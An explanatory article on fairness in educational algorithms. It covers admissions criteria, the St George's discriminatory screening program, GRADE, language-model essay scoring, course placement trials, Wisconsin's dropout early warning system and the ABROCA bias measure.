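In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the university to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their preparation. Under this criterion, the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance as she would have had, on average, as a member of the other group, where she might have got any test score. Since nobody's chance is higher than hers, that average can equal hers only if everyone in the other group has the same chance as she does. The same argument in reverse covers her own group. The path-specific rule that Nilforoshan and colleagues tested led to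 the same result. Real disadvantage is rarely uniform, but if it took exactly 50 points off every affected applicant's score, the rule would allow a more sensible policy, with thresholds 50 points apart.

Nilforoshan and colleagues say every stakeholder would favour the better policy, but they assume that stakeholders care only about the number of graduates and the diversity of the class. An applicant with a low score would be better off with the lottery, and someone who thinks it is wrong for race to affect admission by any route might accept fewer graduates to prevent it. The result is still a strong warning for a university that adopts a causal rule because it wants to help a disadvantaged group, but it doesn't rule out causal reasoning altogether. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) revisits the same simulated college and finds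 another causal measure that many of the efficient policies satisfy.

### Percent plans

A percent plan guarantees a university place to the top students at every school in a state. Texas introduced one in 1997, after a court stopped its universities from considering race. Such a plan meets demographic parity, one of the six definitions, with schools as the groups, because the same share of each school's students qualifies.

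A percent plan does nearly the reverse of what England did in 2020. It would guarantee a place to a strong student at a school with no past As, because the school's past results don't count. A student who just misses the cutoff at a strong school loses out, even if she is better prepared than everyone admitted from a weak one. The plan increases racial diversity only to the extent that schools are segregated. If every school had the same racial mix, it would do little for minority applicants.

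The evidence on students who get in by class rank is fairly encouraging. *Efficacy vs Equity* uses Texas data to simulate adding other requirements to rank-based admission. Adding SAT or ACT scores would significantly reduce minority enrolment, with only minimal gains in college grades and four-year graduation. In a similar case from South Korea, each high school can nominate a couple of students for Seoul National University's regional-balance track. According to Jung-Ah Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, students from this track graduated with an average grade of 3.67, compared with 3.61 for regular admissions. But the share of the track's students who came from greater Seoul rose from 52% in 2020 to 62% in 2024. Letting every school nominate students doesn't guarantee regional balance if the university still chooses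 among the nominees.

Percent plans and other race-neutral policies have been a poor substitute for affirmative action where racial diversity is the goal. Gupta (2023), in *California's long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what's to come*, reports that they fell far short in California, which banned the use of race at its public universities in the late 1990s. Such policies can also have odd side effects. After protests about low minority enrolment, UCLA adopted a "holistic" process in 2006, which considers the whole application. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* finds that this raised the minority share of admitted students by about three percentage points, but lowered the admission rates of applicants with high test scores, low family incomes and less educated parents within every racial group.

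### Rules for disadvantage, and for more than one university

Jung-Ah Lee's own proposal is to correct for family background by a published formula. If M is an applicant's exam score and S is her family's socioeconomic rank from 0 (poorest) to 1, then her corrected score is

M + α × (0.5 − S)

The university fills its regular places by raw score. It then creates extra places for applicants from the poorer half whose corrected score reaches the original threshold, so no one loses a place to them. The only value judgement in the formula is α, which politicians and universities would set openly.

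Jung-Ah Lee tested this rule on the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds. The top tenth, 638 students, got regular places. With α at 5, 10 and 15 points, the rule added 4, 6 and 9 students. It would therefore need few extra places, but the benefit would also be small, because even the largest setting gives the poorest student only 7.5 points, whereas the gap associated with one standard deviation in family background is several dozen points. A larger α would help more people but would need more places, and a university without room to expand would again have to choose between applicants. The data also don't include later outcomes, so Lee couldn't test whether the extra students would do as well as the regular ones.

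Universities can also adjust their existing admissions rules. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) used data on thousands of real applicants to compare bonus points, quotas and changes to the weights of different parts of the application. It found that simple policies could admit more disadvantaged students without much loss of quality. However, class is a weak proxy for race. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (Xiang and Rubin, 2015) simulated US law school admissions in which poor applicants received the advantage previously given to Black applicants. In the simulation, the number of Black students at the top schools fell sharply.

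All these rules apply to one university at a time, but applicants usually apply to several. *Systemic Fairness and College Admissions* (2026) examines fairness across the whole system of colleges. In the earlier example, a capable applicant from group B had a 40% chance of a place and one from group A had an 80% chance. If three universities made independent mistakes at those rates, 78% of B's capable applicants and 99% of A's would get at least one offer, a gap of 21 points. If all three bought the same model, they would reject the same people, and the gap would stay at 40 points. Each university's own figures would be the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues also find that whether a school should drop its test can depend on what a competing school does.

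### Is one threshold fair when schooling is unequal?

Some people hold that a university is fair if it predicts success as accurately as it can and admits everyone above the same score. Others reply that unequal schooling has already shaped the outcome being predicted. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* similarly warns that a model could deny places to applicants from a minority group if earlier students from that group did badly.

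A single threshold produces the most graduates, and switching to equal opportunity in the earlier example resulted in 96 fewer. The loss was that large because the next applicants in line had a score of 0.3 instead of 0.8. Applicants near the threshold of a selective university usually have much closer scores. Replacing 100 people who have an 80% chance of success with 100 who have a 75% chance results in five fewer graduates, compared with 50 fewer per 100 replaced in the example. The small academic differences in the studies by Gaebler and colleagues and *Efficacy vs Equity* suggest that modest departures from the best ranking reduce academic success only slightly, although the loss grows as a university reaches further down the list.

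A single threshold also may not treat equally talented students equally. In Garg and colleagues' model, the groups are equally able and the estimates are calibrated, yet in the illustration an outstanding student in group B has a 69% chance of a place, compared with 90% for an equally able student in group A. Defenders of a single threshold can fairly say that a university has to work with the evidence it has, but the university also decides what evidence to collect and can put more effort into assessing applicants from schools it doesn't know.

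The evidence on university grades gives the critics less support. If admissions scores simply understated what disadvantaged students could do, those students should do better at university than predicted. SAT studies mostly found that Black students in the US did worse than predicted. But university grades may themselves be unfair, so they can't settle the question. If unequal schooling has left a student less prepared, a place without extra support may not help her much. However, Xiang and Rubin found that race-based preferences neither substantially helped nor harmed minority law students academically, compared with class-based ones. Their data come from the 1990s and from people who had already finished a first degree.

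Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when the people judging a policy differ only in how much they value diversity, every efficient policy admits the best-scoring applicants within each group, but the thresholds can differ between groups. The theorem therefore doesn't support a single threshold for everyone. A single threshold is the efficient choice for someone who puts no value on diversity. Someone who does value it should still want accurate predictions, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue, because accurate predictions help the university find the people in each group who are most likely to succeed.

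## What happens when software learns to imitate admissions readers?

Accurate software helps a university only if it predicts something worth knowing. Some admissions software predicts how the university's staff would judge an application, so it learns any prejudice in their past judgements.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written application alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, did some of this screening himself and decided to automate it, both to save work and because he hoped a program would be more consistent than people. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* (2019) describes how he studied his colleagues' choices and wrote a program to mimic them. By 1979 the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and from 1982 it did all the initial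 screening.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added three on average. In a blog post, Collier (2020) recalls coming across an administrator, William Evans, using the program in November 1986, when Collier was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked Evans to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and would get an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman and would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

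A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission published its report in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted the finding and revised its procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

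*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected. The commission criticised staff who had never found out what the program contained, as well as those who knew and said nothing. It recommended that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. It also wanted application forms to ask about ethnic origin, because a school can't tell whether it rejects minority applicants more often without knowing how many apply.

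Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had added no new bias. Human selectors at other schools may have been no fairer. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990, found that minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to get in, after accounting for qualifications and some other predictors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Because St George's used a program, Collier could demonstrate the discrimination by changing two entries on a screen, which nobody can do with a committee.

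### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin received nearly three times as many PhD applications in 2013 as in the early 1990s. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe the system they built to help its admissions committee. GRADE learned from 1,467 applications made between 2009 and 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision. It used grades, test scores, previous universities, research interests and the wording of recommendation letters. If x stands for these features and w for their weights, its estimate of an applicant's chance of admission was

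P(admitted | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The training procedure fitted the weights to past decisions and used a penalty to push unhelpful ones to zero. Only 58 of the 427 features kept a nonzero weight.

In 2013, the department used GRADE to sort 588 applications into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the possible admissions had to get a full review. For each of the others, a professor checked the score, which took about a fifth as long, and did a full review if the score looked wrong. The committee then gave 103 applications a second round of reviews and made the final decisions. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut the total reading time from 549 hours to 145.

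GRADE predicted the committee's decision correctly for 87.1% of applicants. The committee admitted only 92 people, so a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE was better at finding clear rejections, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But a "mistake" here means only that the committee admitted someone GRADE would have rejected. If the committee wrongly rejected a capable applicant and GRADE predicted the rejection, the evaluation counted the prediction as correct. The reviewers also saw GRADE's scores that year, so some of the agreement may be due to its influence on them.

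When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned all three zero weight. They concluded that the department based its decisions on academic merit, but the zero weights don't establish this. Suppose the committee admitted 20% of applicants from most good colleges but only 10% of equally strong applicants from women's colleges. One of GRADE's features was the log odds of admission for past applicants from the same institution, which would be about −1.4 for the first kind of college and −2.2 for the second. That feature would account for the whole disadvantage, so gender could get zero weight. The model also gave zero weight to grades from earlier graduate study, and that doesn't prove professors ignored them.

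The department used GRADE for seven years and dropped it in 2020. In *The Death and Life of an Admissions Algorithm* (Burke, 2020), a university spokesperson said that changes in data and software had made it too difficult to maintain. The department announced the decision only after Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in California, criticised the system on Twitter. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the department had decided earlier in the year, so Musthafa's posts can't have caused the decision. Manish Raghavan, one of the researchers who proved the impossibility theorem, told Burke he was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how GRADE's scores differed between demographic groups.

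### Virginia Tech and other current users

Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places in its autumn 2025 class, and each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score every essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Virginia Tech (2025) then announced that a language model would replace one of the two readers. A second person now reads the essay only if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. The university adds in its *FAQs* (2025) that the AI only confirms the human score and that people make all admissions decisions.

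Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment there, said the model learned from past essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). He expected it to save at least 8,000 hours. A second human reading of all the previous year's essays, at two minutes each, would take about 7,700 hours, so his estimate seems to leave little time for resolving disagreements.

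The two-point rule is stricter than the old one, but it detects only disagreement. If past readers undervalued one group's essays and current readers still do, the human and the model will agree, and nobody will look again. A bias in the model alone could also matter, even though only the human score counts. For example, the model might give an essay that deserves a 7 the right score if the writer is from group A, but a 6 if she is from group B. If a harsh human reader gives the essay a 4, the three-point difference brings in a second reader for group A's writer, but the difference for group B's writer is only two points, so the 4 stands. If a generous reader gives it a 9 instead, group A's writer keeps the 9 and group B's gets a second reader. Over many essays, the rule would correct more of the overly harsh scores in group A and more of the overly generous scores in group B.

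Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the model for "accuracy and fairness". Neither announcement defines fairness or gives results by group.

Other universities use AI differently. Gecker reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced a backlash in January 2025 after its student newspaper revealed that the university was using software to evaluate the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family. These summaries can help applicants by pointing out difficulties a tired reader would have missed, but any omissions can hurt the applicants affected. At Caltech, applicants who submit research projects discuss them on video with a chatbot, and faculty review the recordings.

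Some researchers have tried to make the software's judgements more specific. In a project described by the University of Colorado Boulder, admissions officers scored short essays from 2008 and 2009 for seven traits, including intrinsic motivation and willingness to help others. A model that imitates ratings like these can still copy the raters' prejudices, but an auditor can see which trait accounts for a gap between groups.

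Nobody knows how common such systems are. On 7 September 2026, Tim Walberg, chair of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, to find out. His letter has three questions:

- How do colleges use AI in choosing whom to admit and who gets their scholarships, and how widespread is this?
- How do they make sure that its outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
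- How do they identify and respond to applicants' own use of AI, and how well does this work?

The second question leaves "impartially" undefined, so a college could answer it with almost any of the criteria in use.

Virginia's study is broader but may not cover admissions. In *House Joint Resolution No. 32* (2026), the state's General Assembly directed its audit commission to survey colleges' AI policies and write a model policy. The commission must consider equity, privacy and transparency, among other subjects, but the resolution doesn't mention admissions. According to All Virginia News' *JLARC Ordered to Study AI Policies Across Virginia's Colleges and Universities* (2026), the work had not fully begun by October. The findings are due by the start of the 2028 legislative session. By then, Virginia Tech will have used its essay reader for at least two admissions cycles.

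### Language models as readers, and as writers

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how closely a language model could match the essay ratings of admissions officers at a US master's programme in public policy. The model scored essays from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as grammar, voice and commitment to public service. Five officers each rated up to 100 essays, and the researchers used these ratings to decide how much each quality should count in a combined score. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings and accounted for about half of the variation in them.

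That is useful for studying thousands of essays, as Isley and colleagues wanted to do, but it wouldn't show that the scores were fair enough to use in admissions. For example, taking half a point off every international applicant's score would leave the correlation within each group unchanged.

Other researchers have given language models whole applications. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) tested four models on applicant profiles that included signs of family background, such as fee waivers, type of school and whether the applicant's parents had been to college. The models tended to favour poorer applicants over richer ones with similar academic records, especially when they had to explain their decisions. A university might welcome this preference, but its strength should depend on the university's policy, not on whether a prompt asks for reasons. Conventional models can be unstable too, as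 Lee and colleagues found when they retrained theirs on resampled data.

Applicants now use language models too, which changes what readers can learn from an essay. Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications to one programme from 2020 to 2025. The programme prohibited AI-written essays, but in 2025 a commercial detector classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). Essays had become much better since ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance.

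If an applicant is writing in a second language, this help may remove a disadvantage that has little to do with public policy, but it also removes evidence of how well she writes on her own, which the programme may have good reason to want.

Better essays did not lead to better results. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for some 400 details of the application. The typical AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, for a total of about 3.5 points. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty was about 6 points. They can't rule out other differences between the applicants, but in a separate experiment, officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for quality and the detector's results. The detector classified about a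 third of the suspected essays as not AI-written, so some honest writers probably received lower ratings too.

Software that learned to imitate readers from essays written before ChatGPT may reward polish that is now weak evidence about the applicant. If it learns from recent scores, it may mark down prose that readers tend to suspect is AI-written, even when the applicant wrote every word.

### Why agreement is the wrong test

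Franglen, Waters and Miikkulainen, and Isley and colleagues all compared software with human readers. Low agreement is a useful warning that the program may not be measuring what trained readers look for, but high agreement shows only that its results resemble theirs. None of the six definitions of fairness mentions agreement with an earlier decision-maker.

Suppose readers assess 1,000 essays from each of two groups, and 400 in each group are strong. The readers pass 80% of the strong essays in group A but only 60% in group B. One program copies their decisions but reverses 5% of them at random. Another copies their decisions but also passes 80 strong essays from group B that they rejected.

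| | Agreement with readers (A, B) | Strong essays passed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | | 80%, 60% |
| Imperfect copy | 95%, 95% | 77%, 59% |
| Program that corrects the bias | 100%, 92% | 80%, 80% |

The copy agrees with the readers equally often in both groups and keeps nearly all of their bias. Judged only by agreement, the program that satisfies equal opportunity seems to perform worse for group B. An evaluator who relied on that measure might even try to correct the program by retraining it to reject the 80 strong essays.

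GRADE's score was within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, while human reviewers came that close to each other on 50.3%. Even matching the human rate would not have shown that GRADE was fair, since two reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice.

### What an audit would measure

An auditor needs a judgement of applicants that doesn't come from the process she is auditing. She could draw a random sample from each group, including people the software ranked low, and ask several readers to assess each file without seeing the applicant's name or the software's score. She could then estimate what share of each group's strong applicants the original process selected. University results can't replace this step, because only admitted applicants have them. The estimate won't be perfect, because the new readers may have prejudices of their own and an essay often reveals a good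 deal about its writer.

The sample also has to be fairly large. At St George's, discrimination may have kept about 3% of applicants from getting an interview. A random check of 20 files would more likely than not have missed them all.

Collier's test takes much less work. An auditor changes an applicant's recorded sex or ethnicity, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the score changes. Any university can do this in an afternoon. A large change is strong evidence of discrimination, but passing the test proves little. GRADE would have passed the test for gender, because gender had no weight in the model, even if it had marked down every applicant from a women's college.

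The audit should also cover the people who use the software. Steve Rolston, a physics professor at the University of Maryland, told Burke that a reader who knows the algorithm favours rejection will inevitably see the file differently. A university can test this by hiding the score from a random half of its readers and comparing the two halves' decisions for each group of applicants. It should also count how often applicants from each group get a full review or a second reader, since an applicant can lose her chance at that stage, before anyone makes a formal decision.

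For language models, the auditor should also score the same files several times, with small changes to the prompt and after each model update. In a system like Virginia Tech's, a one-point shift can determine whether another person reads the essay.

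## Which errors matter when a system places students in courses or predicts dropout?

US community colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, so their most important sorting happens after admission. A college decides whether a new student can start college-level mathematics and English or must first pass remedial courses, which take time and money but don't count toward a degree.

### Two ways to misplace a student

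A college can place a capable student in a remedial class (under-placement) or an unready student in a college-level course she fails (over-placement). It can count the failures, but it never learns what grade the capable student would have earned in the college-level course, a problem called selective labels.

Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield (2012), in *Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, estimated both errors in two community college systems, one urban and one statewide, that relied on short commercial tests. They modelled the grades of students who had gone straight into college-level courses, using test scores, school records and demographic details, and then applied the model to everyone who had taken the tests. They counted only severe errors, meaning remedial students who would have earned a B or better and students placed directly in college-level courses who would fail.

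By this measure, the tests severely misplaced about one in four students in mathematics and one in three in English, mostly by placing them too low. In the city system, more than a third of the students sent to remedial English could have earned at least a B in the college-level course.

The threshold for direct placement depends on how bad each error is. If U is the harm of an unnecessary remedial course, O is the harm of failing a college-level course and p is the student's chance of success, direct placement is the better bet when

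p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + U)

A college that requires a 75% chance of success before placing a student in a college-level course treats a failure there as three times as bad as an unnecessary remedial course. Scott-Clayton and colleagues infer from colleges' cutoffs that the colleges worried much more about over-placement than under-placement. One likely reason is that instructors and classmates notice a failing student more readily than a bored one in a remedial class.

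Using school records instead of the tests, with the same number of students in remedial classes, would have prevented four to eight severe errors per 100 students in most of the samples. But in the city system, it would also have raised the share of Black students sent to remedial English by 11 percentage points and lowered the share of Asian students sent there by nearly 25. Black students would have made up 15% of the college-level English class instead of 31%. Severe errors would have fallen for most groups, but not for Black students in English or Asian students in mathematics, and a college that looked only at its overall error rate would miss these differences.

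Combining school records with test scores reduced these shifts without removing them. Lowering the cutoff would do more to reduce them. If the city system used school records to send 35% of students to remedial English instead of about 80%, the rate of severe errors would fall by nine percentage points, and the success rate in college-level English would barely change. Scott-Clayton and colleagues suggest that a college could lower its cutoff far enough that no group faces more remediation than before.

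### What happened when colleges tried it

These results come from simulations that rely on guesses about how low-scoring students would have done in courses they never took. The Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness, a research partnership, ran two randomized trials that avoid this problem. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combines the results for 29,999 students at 12 colleges in New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin. The colleges placed some students by test alone and others by a method that also considered school grades.

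In New York, an algorithm predicted each student's chance of passing the college-level course, and faculty chose the cutoff. The other colleges used simpler rules that let a student start at college level if she met any one of several cutoffs, such as a minimum school grade average.

Both methods led to the same placement for 68% of students in English and 81% in mathematics. The table shows what happened to the rest over nine semesters.

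| Effect of the new method | Completed first college-level course | Earned a credential or transferred to a four-year college |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up to college-level English | +7.6 points | +1.6 points* |
| Moved up to college-level mathematics | +8.1 points | +1.5 points* |
| Moved down to remedial English | −7.0 points | −5.1 points |
| Moved down to remedial mathematics | −3.4 points* | −0.9 points* |

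\* Not statistically significant.

How much students benefit from being moved up is less certain than whether they benefit. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* reports a gain of about nine points for these students in the New York trial, while Litschwartz and colleagues estimate about five points for the same colleges.

The new method predicted success better than the tests did, but the students it moved down did worse. If accuracy were the reason for the gains, those students should have benefited too. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the method helped because it let more students skip remedial courses.

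This changes what counts as an error. In English, about 45% of the disputed students completed the college-level course if they started in it, compared with 37% if the college sent them to a remedial class first. A model that predicts success would classify a student with a 45% chance of completing the course as unready. If she started at college level and failed, an auditor would record an over-placement, even though the remedial class would have lowered her chances. As with admissions, the useful prediction is how much the decision changes the outcome, and comparing error rates based on who passes doesn't measure that.

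The trials found no clear differences in the effect of moving up between men and women, between Black, Hispanic and white students, or between students who did and didn't qualify for need-based federal grants. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trials could detect only differences of at least 6 to 15 points, depending on the groups. They would not have detected the difference if a method had helped one group by 8 points and another by 3. Students with school grade averages below 3.0 gained at least as much from moving up as those with better grades.

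Across all 29,999 students, the new method had no significant effect on the main outcomes, since most placements didn't change and some students moved down. The trials never tested direct placement for students classed as unready under both methods, who made up 62% of those tested in mathematics. Remedial courses may still help some of them.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

A placement rule determines which course a student can take, but an early warning system only identifies students who may be at risk of dropping out. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used more than 40 pieces of information about each middle school student, including race and family income, to estimate her chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled her risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high.

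In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two high school students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, said they were shocked to learn about DEWS. The article reports that DEWS's predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Yet *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which analysed state data on about 215,000 students, found that DEWS sorted students accurately by risk.

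These findings are compatible. DEWS gave about 11% of students the high-risk label, and nearly 70% of those students graduated on time, so most of its alarms were false. That is probably what the three-quarters figure refers to. But about 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, so high-risk students were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to. If we count only the high-risk label as a prediction of dropout, DEWS was wrong about roughly one student in nine. That error rate is a poor measure of how useful DEWS was, because a system that flagged nobody would have been wrong less often.

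The comparison by race depends even more on which error rate we use. In the 2019–20 school year, 94% of white students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. The table uses those two rates, but its other numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Flagged, but graduate | All who graduate | Share of flags that are wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Black students | 400 | 240 | 750 | 60% | 32% |
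| 1,000 white students | 60 | 42 | 940 | 70% | 4.5% |

Here a flag is more likely to be wrong for a white student than for a Black student, but among students who will graduate, Black students are seven times as likely as white students to be flagged. The article in The Markup doesn't specify which of these error rates was worse for Black and Hispanic students.

Perdomo and colleagues found that among students whose true graduation rate was 80%, white students had a score of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. The scores were too pessimistic for both groups, but more so for white students. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would reach white students before non-white students who were just as likely to drop out. This calibration failure hurts non-white students if the help is useful. If being labelled at risk mainly stigmatises students, the false positive rate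 matters more.

It is unclear whether the labels led to useful help. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label, who should otherwise be nearly identical. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, which is consistent with a large benefit or none.

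Part of the difficulty is not knowing what schools did with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how they responded. If the labels had no effect, schools may have given students poor help or none at all.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and average test scores. Among the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school-based one. They argue that helping either group would produce about the same number of extra graduates, because both contain many students with room to improve.

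That argument assumes that help raises every student's chances of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, the full model would produce 4.9 extra graduates per 100 students helped and the school-based model 4.0. The school-based model also misses struggling students at good schools. Like England's 2020 grading model, it judges students by their school, but the consequences are milder because a student at a weak school gets an offer of help instead of a lower grade. The money can also go to smaller classes, which help students without labelling anyone.

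In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused DEWS and removed its data from schools' dashboards while it explored other tools.

### Predicting who will finish college

Colleges use similar models to decide which students need advice. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested several such models on data from a national study of US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models used 27 commonly used variables, including school grades, family background and race, to predict whether students who went to a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after finishing high school. The table shows the errors of a random forest, a widely used type of model.

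| | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | 12% | 6% | 21% | 19% |
| Did not earn one, but the model predicted success | 65% | 73% | 28% | 33% |

Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. That is true in the first row, but in the second row the model is more accurate for those groups. Combining the rows using each group's graduation rate shows that the model is right about roughly three-quarters of the students in every group. But its mistakes differ by group, because it more often predicts failure for Black and Hispanic students who succeed and success for white and Asian students who don't.

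The researchers tried four methods for reducing these gaps. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups during training made little difference. Altering the other predictors so that they revealed less about race helped more, especially for Black students. The most effective method added a fairness constraint to the training and narrowed the gaps on all four fairness measures. Another method that used a constraint reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted success. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a constraint usually lowers accuracy.

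None of the four methods closed the gaps completely, but the study doesn't rule out equalizing error rates with other methods. Gándara and colleagues left out methods that adjust predictions after training, partly because colleges are less likely to accept them. One such method sets a separate threshold for each group, which can equalize a chosen error rate directly, as in the admissions example.

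### The same false alarm in two colleges

Suppose two colleges use this model, and each has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white students who will graduate. At each college, the model wrongly flags 190 of the Black students and 120 of the white students.

The first college offers tutoring to students the model flags. Seventy more Black students than white students get an offer they don't need, which takes some staff time. The more serious error, shown in the second row of the table, is failing to flag a student who will not finish. The model misses 65% of the white students who will not finish, compared with 33% of the Black students, so white students are worse off by this measure.

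At the second college, advisers encourage flagged students to switch to an easier major, and one in ten does. The false alarms now harm nineteen Black students and twelve white students, who leave subjects in which they would have earned a degree.

Equal false positive rates would therefore protect students at the second college but could hurt them at the first. To equalize the rates, the first college might flag fewer Black students, and some of those who lost their tutoring would then drop out. That college would do better to compare how many struggling students the model misses in each group. A vendor that sells the same model to both colleges can't choose the right criterion for them, and neither can a state that doesn't know how its schools use the scores.

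A single college may use a flag in both ways. An adviser who offers a flagged student tutoring might also advise against a hard course. Townsend recalls in The Markup that a counsellor wouldn't recommend her for Advanced Placement courses because she had been struggling. She applied anyway, with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and enjoyed the courses. She doesn't suggest that the counsellor used her DEWS score, but a high-risk label could easily make such advice more common.

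*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a history of stigmatising "the dropout". The objection is strong when a student gets only a label, but weaker when the label leads to tutoring that she wants and would otherwise have missed. Even then, a college could often offer the tutoring without telling her instructors that she was predicted to drop out.

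### Race as a predictor

The Markup reported in 2021 that several large US universities used advising software from the company EAB that included race in its risk scores, so two students with the same grades and finances can get different risk estimates because one is Black and the other is white. Townsend and Newton objected to the same use of race in DEWS.

There is only weak evidence that including characteristics such as race makes a model more accurate, which is the usual defence for including them. Gándara and colleagues cite two studies, one at a large research university and one at Virginia's community colleges, in which including them made almost no difference to accuracy. In the university study, including them made the predictions slightly fairer, but large racial gaps remained either way.

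The argument for using race is stronger when flagged students get help. If a race-blind model overestimates how well Black students will do, the college will offer too few of them tutoring, and including race could correct that. A college can check whether its model makes this error. If it doesn't, the small gain in accuracy hardly justifies telling an adviser that a student is at risk partly because she is Black. A college can also use race to audit the results without including it in the score.

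### ABROCA

Researchers who study educational software often summarise the difference between groups in a single number called ABROCA, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases a model finds against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen student who will drop out gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; DEWS had an AUC of 0.80.

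ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves. If ROC_A(t) is the share of true cases the model finds in group A when its false positive rate is t, then

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

The absolute value matters because the curves can cross. Suppose a model can find half of the future dropouts in group A without any false alarms, but has to flag everyone to find the rest. In group B, it can't find any dropouts without false alarms, but it finds them all once it has flagged half of the students who will stay. If the curves are straight lines between these points, both groups have an AUC of 0.75, so comparing AUCs would reveal no difference, but ABROCA is 0.17. A college with little money for tutoring would serve group A better, while one that could help half its students would serve group B better.

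The absolute value also makes ABROCA almost always above zero, even when a model works equally well for both groups, because chance differences between the curves add to the total and never cancel out. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found that the measure is skewed toward larger values when samples are small and the groups' AUCs are similar. The problem is worse when one group is much smaller than the other or when the outcome is rare, and both are common in dropout data. A college with 40 Native American students could easily find a worryingly high ABROCA that is mostly noise.

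*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) develops a significance test for ABROCA. A simple way to build such a test is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how often chance alone produces an ABROCA as large as the observed one. But with few students, a test may miss a real difference, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

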